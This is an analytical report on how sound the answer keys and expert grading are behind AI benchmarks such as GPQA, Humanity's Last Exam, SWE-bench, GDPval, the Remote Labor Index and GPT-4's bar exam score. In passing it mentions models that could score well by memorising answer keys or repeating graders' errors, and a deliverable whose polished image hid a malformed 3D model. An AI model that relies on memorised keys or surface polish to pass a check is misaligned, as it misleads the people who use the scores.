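Many benchmarks avoid grading long answers. An expert writes a hard question with a short answer, and a program or an LLM judge compares each model's final answer with the answer key. This makes grading fast and consistent, but it still depends on expert judgement. The expert had to work through a long argument to reach the answer, and anyone who checks it has to follow that argument or construct another. A specialist can overlook a false step in a colleague's solution, just as they can in an AI report. If the key is wrong, the grader marks correct answers as wrong.

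A question's author usually submits it with an answer key and an explanation. Other specialists try or review the question, and the organisers drop questions that seem faulty or too easy. Faulty questions still get through. A post by Stanford AI Lab divides them into ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading problems, and gives an error rate of up to 5% for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that need no specialist knowledge.

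### Second experts in GPQA

GPQA, released in 2023, is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and two other specialists in the same field, called validators, tried to answer each one. A GPQA author later described the results in a post on an NYU website.

The validators chose the author's answer only 65% of the time, but fewer than 35% of the keys may have been wrong, because the questions were hard and validators made mistakes. For example, if 10% of the questions were faulty, and validators matched the key on 20% of those and 70% of the rest, they would match it 65% of the time overall.

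The GPQA researchers read all the validators' responses to separate bad questions from validators' mistakes. In a quarter of the cases where validators had chosen a different answer from the question writer's, they described their own mistake. Counting these cases as agreement raises the rate from 65% to 74%, so the post estimates that up to 26% of the questions collected may have been faulty. The true share could be lower, since some validators may never have noticed their mistakes. It could also be higher, because validators who learn the question writer's answer may concede too easily, as some medical experts may have done after reading GPT-5's comments.

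Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a smaller set of questions that both validators answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. This selection removes many faulty questions, but validators can still reach the expected answer to some. In one quantum computing question, the wording and one coefficient were wrong, yet a physicist said the intended option was still recognisable as the right one. The post estimates that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions are sound. Its author guessed that few validators had agreed with an answer key by mistake, but had not measured this.

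Recent scores suggest that the true share is near the top of that range. By September 2026, the best models matched about 95% of the Diamond keys, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it. If a quarter of the keys were wrong, models from several developers could hardly have scored so high unless they had memorised the keys or learned to predict the question writers' mistakes.

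### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a larger set that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in 2025. It has 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) describe its construction in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

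Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. They could submit an exact-answer question only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model solved it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers. The reviewers and organisers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates and then to the 2,500 public questions, and kept others as a private set.

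The reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) had graduate degrees in their fields, but their main job was to help contributors write precise, closed questions. Their instructions allowed them to leave an explanation unchecked if checking it would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). GPQA's validators, however, had to answer each question themselves, and the NYU post roughly budgets 15 minutes per specialist for this. HLE's organisers later acknowledged that reviewers weren't expected to verify the solutions fully, and offered rewards to people who found errors after the release.

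Contributors also had strong incentives to find questions that models failed, because they got nothing for a sound question that the models could solve. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

### Why this filter concentrates wrong keys

When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail. A filter that keeps only the questions models fail will therefore remove many sound questions but hardly any with wrong keys.

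This filtering can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and the models "failed" all of these. Then 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%, would have had wrong keys. If the initial rate were only 2%, the rate after filtering would still be 11%. The real numbers must differ, because contributors could revise a question and try again, and reviewers removed some of the bad ones. But HLE could have ended up with many wrong keys even if contributors weren't especially careless. The effect also grows as models improve, because fewer sound questions survive the filter.

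HLE's automated grading can't correct these errors, because the LLM judge that compares a model's answer with the key is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the key.

A recent audit of medical exam questions also found that suspect answer keys were concentrated among questions that models fail. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 keys without seeing any other model's answers, and a second reviewer then tried to defend each key it had flagged. All twelve tested models had missed 94 of the questions, with at least eight choosing the same other answer. After the second review, 59 of these 94 keys (63%) were still flagged, compared with 66 of the other 518 (13%). A flag could mean that the key was wrong or outdated, or that the question was ambiguous. The auditor was itself a language model and may have shared the other models' mistakes,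 so clinicians would have to review the flagged questions before anyone could treat these shares as error rates.

### FutureHouse's audit

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own search agent, Crow, and independent specialists. FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the answers (95% confidence interval ±3.7 percentage points). Research supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation.

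The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also describes the audit as a mix of human review and AI analysis. A search agent can find an obscure paper that a specialist would miss, but it can also misread one, and the confidence interval doesn't account for such misreadings. An answer that contradicts a published paper may still be right, since the paper may be mistaken and HLE accepted questions based on contributors' unpublished research.

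One disputed question asks for the "beyond-use date" of a single-dose ampoule punctured in a sterile environment, meaning how long after opening staff may still use the drug. HLE's answer is one hour. The contributor cited chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing sterile drugs, and acknowledged that using the drug immediately was best practice, but insisted that the official limit was one hour.

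FutureHouse read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applied to single-dose vials but not to ampoules. A vial has a rubber stopper that a needle can pierce, while staff have to break an ampoule open. On this reading, staff must use an ampoule's contents at once. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found a likely source of the confusion in a slide on the California pharmacy board's website, which could give the impression that the limit applied to ampoules too.

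If FutureHouse is right, any model that answered "immediately" was correct, and marking it wrong helped the question pass the filter. A reviewer with five minutes might have found the slide and taken it as confirmation. FutureHouse noted that AI research tools often reach HLE's answer the same way, so a model could score better by trusting a slide than by reading the standard. The wording may also be part of the problem. "Puncture" suits a vial better than an ampoule, so the contributor may have had vials in mind.

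A harder dispute to settle concerns a multiple-choice question about what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. HLE's answer is nectar, but FutureHouse found no good source for this. However, several of the other options name species from New Zealand, where, according to the contributor's explanation, nobody has found a snakefly. A specialist could therefore rule out most of the alternatives and choose nectar without having seen the original record. HLE's organisers complain that some outside reviewers checked answers as if the questions were open-ended, when the task was to choose the most plausible option. That seems a fair defence of this question, but only if someone has reported a snakefly feeding on nectar.

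### The organisers' lower estimates

HLE's organisers had audited the questions twice themselves before the release, each time using a sample of 200 from the whole set. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve the questions in full. When a student reported an error, the student, the organisers and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised questions with similar problems. Their final estimate of disagreement for the public set was 15.4%. If this comes from one sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

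After FutureHouse published its audit, the organisers arranged another review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several reviewers for each question. They found disagreement on about 18% of the questions, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed.

The organisers argue that a single reviewer isn't enough for such specialised questions. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an important source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Asking the question's author to respond can bring out such information, but the author has the most reason to defend the answer key and may talk reviewers out of a valid objection.

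The way the organisers handled dissent seems to explain much of the gap between their figure of 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. Under the stricter rule, the organisers' figure rises by seven points, which is most of the eleven-point gap. Several other differences could explain the rest. FutureHouse excluded questions with images and checked whether answers conflicted with the literature, while the organisers included health questions and asked whether experts still disagreed.

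*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed HLE physics questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Some others had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer was based on 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, so a model could reason correctly and still lose the point.

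| Review of HLE | Questions | What counted as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Sample of the whole set | Disagreement after discussion | 15.4% |
| The same organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement among several reviewers | about 18% |
| The same organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert dissents | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
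| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | Answer incorrect or physically impossible | 16% |

All of these figures depend on people or models that can also be wrong. Even by the lowest estimate, experts dispute about one key in seven, although specialists wrote the questions and other specialists reviewed them.

### Repairing the set

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the technology company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation separately, and several models tried each question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then decided whether the question could stay as it was. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and Alibaba's experts chose the final version.

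Reviewers accepted 668 of HLE's 2,500 questions without changes, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The other 73% were not necessarily wrong. The reviewers marked a question as uncertain if they couldn't settle it, perhaps because the experts disagreed or because it relied on an unstated convention. Some of the revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score.

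By a rough estimate from the published scores, about a quarter of the text-only questions had revisions that could affect a score. Where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points. On the full text-only set it rose by about 10 points. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up about 10/38, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation for the other six models in the published results gives between 24% and 29%.

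This is close to FutureHouse's figure, but the two measure different things. Some changes only fixed a question's wording or notation, and such faults made up 95% of the problems in the text of the revised computer science questions. When the fault was in the answer, the answer was usually incorrect. Incomplete, vague or badly formatted answers were less common in every subject.

The large gain in accuracy is weaker evidence for the corrections than it appears, because models' answers helped identify suspicious questions and models suggested some of the repairs. Zhai and colleagues say that human experts made the final decisions, but if those experts gave the models' suggestions too much weight, the new keys would match models' answers more often even where the old keys were right. A better test would be to have specialists solve a sample of the revised questions without seeing the old key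 or any model's answer.

One of the corrections is debatable. In speculative decoding, a method of speeding up a language model, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target accepts the proposals if both models are the same. The original answer was slightly less than always, because graphics processors can produce small numerical differences between the two. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, because the two models' probabilities are equal in theory. The new answer is correct for the algorithm, but an engineer who runs the check on real hardware could defend the old one.

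### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming tasks taken from real problems in open-source software. A model changes the code to fix the problem, and the change counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. These tests serve as the answer key in place of short answers, and they are wrong if they reject code that does what the task asked.

OpenAI created the set in 2024 because many tasks in the original SWE-bench had this fault. Professional software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three judging each one independently, and OpenAI kept 500. This screening was much more thorough than HLE's review, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faulty tasks passed it.

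For this audit, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the tasks, a solution could pass the tests only if it was written in a particular way. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working program that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. A further 5.1% had other faults.

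OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. As with HLE's filter, tasks whose tests reject correct solutions are much more likely to be in that group. If none of the other 362 tasks were faulty, the rate for the full set would be 82 out of 500, or about 16%. The true rate is probably higher but well below 59%. Tests that reject correct code should be rare among the tasks o3 solved regularly, though some of those tasks may have tests that accept incorrect code.

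The engineers in the audit may have found more faults partly because they knew where to look. They examined a small group of tasks that models often failed, while the first reviewers had to assess 1,699 tasks. Clinicians also found errors more easily when someone pointed them to a suspicious passage.

OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Software engineers, working in groups of five, separately reviewed the same flagged tasks and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. The seven-point gap therefore comes entirely from the method of review.

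The best model had already passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, as OpenAI estimates, the model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, so faulty tests can raise a model's score as well as lower it.

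## What do professionals' preferences between AI and human work show?

Developers ask professionals to compare a model's work with a person's on tasks that no hidden test can check, such as writing a sales forecast or a training manual. The best-known benchmark of this kind is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and estate agents. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, and its main results come from experts' comparisons on those.

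### From request to verdict

*GDPval*, a 2026 poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, shows a task written for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The task is to write a PDF manual that the other concierges can follow when they enter these reservations. The request includes two Word documents, one listing the steps and one containing screenshots. The manual has to be easy to follow, professionally branded, and suitable for print and screen.

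At least three people reviewed every task, partly to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the material provided. A model gets the request and the two documents and produces a PDF. A grader from the same occupation receives the same material and two unlabelled manuals, one from the human expert and one from the model. The grader decides which is better, or that they are equal, and writes a justification. The model scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

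OpenAI ran each model three times on each task, and three graders judged each output, which gave nine verdicts per task and 1,980 in total for each model. A grader's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average, about a quarter of the time an expert needed to do the task.

In the golf club task, appearance is part of the request, so a grader is right to mark down an ugly manual. But a missing step would do more harm, because concierges would enter reservations wrongly. The grader can find a missing step only by checking each manual against the list of steps.

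### How often two graders agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement between two graders of the same output as

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H₁ and H₂ are the two scores. Two graders who both prefer the human's work get 1, a grader who declares a tie and one who picks a winner get 0.5, and graders who pick opposite winners get 0. The average was 70.8%. OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time.

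Half credit for near misses raises the agreement that graders would reach by chance. If a model wins a share w of comparisons, loses a share l and ties a share t, two graders who pick verdicts at random in those proportions have an expected agreement of

1 − 2wl − t(1 − t)

Chance agreement is 50%, its lowest possible value, if wins and losses are equally likely and there are no ties. It is about 56% if wins, losses and ties are all equally likely. The human graders therefore achieved about 42% of the possible agreement beyond chance in the first case and 34% in the second. These figures are close to the kappa of about 0.38 for physicians marking HealthBench criteria, even though GDPval's graders spent far longer on each verdict.

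The same correction for chance makes the automated grader look weaker. Its raw agreement was only five percentage points below that of the human graders, but it achieved just 31% of the possible agreement beyond chance using the lower estimate of chance agreement, and 23% using the higher one.

Patwardhan and colleagues considered Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha less suitable for their scores, which are ordered, with a tie between a win and a loss. That is a weak reason to leave out alpha, which can also give partial credit when scores are ordered.

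### Why agreement was lower for stronger models

Graders agreed most about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak outputs are easier to tell apart from the human's work and less likely to be preferred over it. As with middling health answers, graders disagree more often when the choice is close.

Part of the fall in agreement also comes from the difference in win rates. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons and GPT-5 won 39.0%. Ignoring ties, two graders picking winners at random at those rates would agree 78% of the time for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-5. Graders who judged both models equally well would still agree less often about GPT-5, so the lower figure doesn't show that they became careless or confused.

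By the same arithmetic, agreement should rise again once models win most comparisons, even if the graders are no better. GPT-5.2 Pro, a later model, won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, which gives a chance agreement of about 57%.

The automated grader also agreed less with people on outputs from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that language models favour their own answers.

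### Could graders tell which work was the model's?

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's graders may have recognised some outputs, because they removed model names from the file names but left style and content alone. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, is less cautious and describes the graders as ranking the AI and human deliverables without knowing which is which.

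The black squares in GPT-5's PDFs were probably more conspicuous than any of these. They appeared in more than half of the files, where characters had failed to display, and a grader who had seen a few such files would soon know which document was the model's.

If graders recognize the AI's work, it's hard to say which way this would push the results. Some professionals may mark down work they believe a machine did, perhaps because they see it as a threat to their job, while others may be impressed that a machine could do it. Recognition could also make two graders agree more often just because they share an attitude to AI. Researchers could measure the problem by asking graders, after each verdict, to guess which deliverable was the model's, and then comparing the verdicts of those who guessed right with those who guessed wrong.

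### What graders rewarded

Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the graders' written justifications to see why models lost. The most common reason across models was not following the instructions fully. Gemini and Grok often left out promised files, didn't use the data supplied, or used the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

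These reasons come from the graders, and each loss received at most one label. A deliverable that lost because of its formatting may also have contained a wrong figure that the grader didn't mention or notice.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall result, winning or tying against human work in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5, which had a lower overall result, did especially well on accuracy.

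The two models' results also varied by file type. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude's win rate was 46% on PDFs, 45% on Excel files and 48% on PowerPoint files, but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 reached 22%. Graders may have given Claude credit for attractive documents, or Claude may have been worse at the plain-text tasks, which, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, come from different occupations and ask for different kinds of work.

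An experiment with GPT-5's instructions gives better evidence about polish. The researchers gave GPT-5 a general prompt, mostly about presentation, with instructions to turn every page into an image, look for text that was cut off or overlapping, and fix any problems. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

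That is a useful estimate of how much formatting matters, but probably not a pure one. The prompt also told the model to check its work against the instructions, which may have improved the content. And graders had good reason to penalise some of the formatting faults, since a client can't use a slide with half its text missing.

There is less evidence about length and confident tone. Longer answers can earn more points under a rubric because they have more chances to meet a criterion, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists HealthBench scores with an adjustment for length. The GDPval researchers seem to have expected longer answers to do worse, because they prompted GPT-5 to avoid excess verbosity and keep its covering message to four sentences. None of their experiments changed only the length or tone of a deliverable, and they would need a test like that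 to show that a confident tone sways expert graders.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) say it isn't clear what OpenAI does to make graders think like a paying customer rather than judge superficial features.

### Whether a client would accept the work

In *Remote Labor Index* (RLI), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explicitly ask evaluators to take the customer's view. They collected 240 freelance projects, most of them from workers on the site Upwork, including product animations, architectural drawings, music and games. The projects took people 29 hours on average, compared with about seven for GDPval's tasks.

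Evaluators see the client's brief, the professional's finished work and the AI's version, and they know which is which. They choose one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and is also better overall.

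The automation rate is the share of projects that receive one of the last two verdicts. Three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides. Under the instructions, they should be fair to the AI and forgive a small flaw in its version if the professional's has a similar one. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

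"Remote Labor Index" reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time and describes this as high reliability, but the figure mainly reflects how bad most of the work was. The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, completed only 2.5% of projects by majority verdict. Two evaluators who accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95.1% of the time. Individual evaluators must have accepted slightly more than the majority did, because they disagreed on 5.6% of verdicts, which requires an average acceptance rate of at least 2.8%. If each accepted 4%, chance agreement would be 92% and kappa about 0.27.

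Evaluators rarely had to look closely. They spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project, less than 1% of the time the professional had spent, and their instructions were to stop once they found a fatal flaw. Some of these flaws were obvious, such as a video that lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes.

To check accuracy as well, Mazeika and colleagues re-examined every AI deliverable that evaluators had accepted. Two of them also re-evaluated one deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected. The first check is thorough, but the second is inconclusive because finding none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of wrongful rejection of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best system's score.

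Evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables and agreed on 56.9% of three-way verdicts. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were between a winner and a tie. If both figures describe pairs of evaluators, GDPval's formula would give an agreement of about 75%, slightly higher than GDPval's own 70.8%. The low acceptance rate for AI work doesn't inflate this figure, which makes it a better measure of the evaluators' consistency than the 94.4%.

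### Newer results

In the first half of 2026, the published GDPval scores still came from human graders. Brand and Burnham report that by February GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The standard version of GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had reached 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. They add that OpenAI doesn't state how many graders judged each output in the later runs. The 2026 poster also gives a top score of roughly 74%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, has no GDPval score among its results.

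Many newer figures labeled GDPval come from GDPval-AA, a version by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It uses the 220 public tasks, but language models judge the outputs, comparing two models' work at a time. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, on which a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds that the higher-rated model's output is preferred.

According to Brand and Burnham, the first version of GDPval-AA used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and had no human work for comparison. The wiki page *GDPval-AA v2* on systems-analysis.ru reports that a second version in June 2026 used three model judges and set human experts' work at roughly 1,000 points. The current version, 2.1, instead sets a DeepSeek model at 1,600. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, then Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857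 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error were about 25 points, so these scores don't reliably rank the three models. The ratings also don't measure how often a professional would prefer a model's work to a colleague's.

Presentation may also affect model judges' preferences. For one task, a production schedule, Artificial Analysis (2026) described Claude Opus 4.6's version as professional-looking and colour-coded, and GPT-5.2's as a simpler table that didn't use the full page. Claude Opus 4.6 also had a much higher overall rating than GPT-5.2. In September, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that the judges would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. Astra took about half as many steps per task (24 versus 45). It may have put less work into finishing touches or into substance, but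 we can't tell which from a single overall preference. For a separate benchmark, AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis has its judges decide separately which output has the deeper analysis and which looks more professional.

People still do the official grading for the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the best score as 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and the newsletter Import AI (2026) give 16.1%, and Import AI dates the result to July.

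| Benchmark and model | Date | Result | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% wins or ties | People in the occupation |
| GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro | by February 2026 | 74% wins or ties | People in the occupation |
| GDPval-AA v2.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 1,866 Elo | Panel of language models |
| RLI, Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% accepted | Three human evaluators |
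| RLI, Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% accepted | Human evaluators |

The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace its human evaluators. The judge opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them, and the Center tuned it to match human verdicts on four earlier models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Model judges may therefore be adequate for deciding which of two models is better, which is how GDPval-AA uses them, but unreliable for deciding whether the work is good enough.

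One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how polish can hide missing work. The client wanted photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed and had no surface textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this.

As AI work improves, human evaluators will also need to examine it more closely. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, and only a closer look showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Chance agreement also falls, from 95% at launch to 73% if evaluators accept 15.8% of projects.

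GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of the time on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of RLI projects. Different grading standards might explain a little of this gap, since RLI's evaluators know which work is the AI's and their training materials list common AI failures. But the RLI projects are also about four times as long and mostly involve images, video or sound, which models handle less well than text. Brand and Burnham also note that the software available to the models was poorly suited to many of the projects. The same evaluators could apply both standards to the same deliverables to show how much the standard matters.

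### What a 50% win rate means

OpenAI's charts mark parity with human experts at 50%. If the score counts ties as successes, a model as good as the experts should score higher than 50%. For example, if 14% of comparisons were ties and the rest were split evenly, the model would win 43% and win or tie 57%. Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 47.6%, was therefore more than 2.4 points short of parity. GPT-5.2 Pro was clearly past parity, since it won 60% of comparisons and lost only 26%.

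A true win rate of 50% means that professionals who spent an hour or more looking at both deliverables preferred the model's as often as the human's. That is good evidence that the model's work looks competent to people who know the job, but graders who chose at random because they couldn't tell good work from bad would produce the same rate. The agreement figures rule out pure guessing across GDPval as a whole, but agreement was lowest for the models closest to parity.

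A model can also reach a 50% win rate when its work contains three times as many serious errors as the human work. Suppose 5% of the human deliverables and 15% of the model's contain a serious error, and graders notice half of these errors. If a noticed error decides the comparison, the model loses about 7 comparisons in 100 this way and wins about 2. In the remaining 90 or so, graders judge by other qualities, such as presentation. If they prefer the model's work in 53% of those, its overall win rate is 50%.

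To assess how serious GPT-5's failures were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts in the same occupations to review a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 3% of the losing deliverables as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and roughly another 26% as bad and unfit for use. About half were acceptable but weaker than the human's version. In the other 23%, the second expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's work.

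The second experts could see from the rating options that the model had lost, which may have made them reluctant to overrule a colleague, so the true rate of reversal could be higher than 23%. The 3% rate of catastrophic errors applies only to GPT-5's losses, because those were all these experts saw. If a grader had preferred a GPT-5 deliverable without noticing a dangerous mistake in it, nobody would have looked at it again.

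## How sound was the grading behind GPT-4's bar exam score?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. News outlets and legal scholars widely repeated the figure. Half of the exam's points come from long written answers, so the claim depended partly on how lawyers had graded the model's essays, and also on which test takers OpenAI compared it with. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but its exam is still a well-documented case of a public claim that relied on expert grading.

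### How the score came to 297

Many US states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Examination, a twelve-hour test worth 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. Six half-hour essays are worth 120 points, and two 90-minute performance tests are worth 80. In a performance test, candidates write a document such as a memo, using only the law and facts in the supplied materials. States set pass marks between 260 and 273, generally with no minimum for any one part, so a good multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays.

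For *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024), Katz, Bommarito and colleagues gave GPT-4 the exam. A program marked the multiple-choice answers, and 75.7% were right, for a score of 157. For the written parts, the researchers used the July 2022 questions and presented them one subquestion at a time because this produced more detailed answers.

Two of the paper's authors, a tenured law professor and an attorney, graded GPT-4's written answers. They compared these with real candidates' answers that state bars publish as "representative good answers", and debated each mark. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tests.

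In the real exam, examiners scale the written marks to the multiple-choice scores so both halves have about the same average and spread. Katz and colleagues' figures instead match a simple proportion of the available points, with 4.2/6 × 120 = 84 for the essays and 4.2/6 × 80 = 56 for the performance tests. Adding the multiple-choice score of 157 gives 297. OpenAI reported 298, which is the total using the best multiple-choice prompt instead of the average.

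Converting marks out of 6 proportionally to the 200-point written scale seems reasonable close to the pass mark. Most states treat 4 out of 6 as a pass, which converts to about 133 points, half of New York's pass mark of 266. The conversion could be less accurate further from the pass mark, because it makes each mark worth about 33 points, while a mark could be worth more or less on the official scale.

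### The comparison group

The percentile had much less documentation than the score. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for OpenAI's source and found none. A footnote in the March 2023 draft of Katz and colleagues' paper puts GPT-4's score "approaching the 90th percentile" on a chart from a recent exam. ABA Journal used the footnote's figure in its headline, *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

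The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, so people rely on unofficial charts. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the benchmark for GPT-4 was the Illinois exam of February 2019, which was similar but not identical to the Uniform exam. Martínez's first objection is that most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The median score was about 264 on the February chart and 282 on the July chart. GPT-4's score is at about the 90th percentile on the February chart but only the 68th on the July chart.

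About 23% of July's candidates are also repeating the exam, so Martínez next estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time takers. Nobody publishes the distribution of first-time takers' scores, so he assumed it was a bell curve. For its average, he doubled their official multiple-choice average of 143.8 to get 287.6, assuming they averaged the same on the written half. He then set the curve's width so that the share of candidates above New York's pass mark matched the state's first-time pass rate. On this curve, GPT-4 is at the 62nd percentile.

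Finally, Martínez compared GPT-4 with those who passed. On his curve, about 31% of first-time takers scored below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-time takers, including the 31% who failed, so it beat (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%, of those who passed. His results also give 45%, though his abstract gives 48%.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
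|---|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 scored well above average on the multiple-choice half of the exam but slightly below average on the written half, which is closer to what lawyers do at work. The overall percentile combines the two halves, so it doesn't show this large gap.

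The 15th percentile in the last row is probably too low, because Martínez treated everyone with fewer than 135 points on the written half as having failed the whole exam, though some of them pass because of their multiple-choice scores. If his other figures are right, GPT-4's written answers beat at least 15% of those who passed, and probably more.

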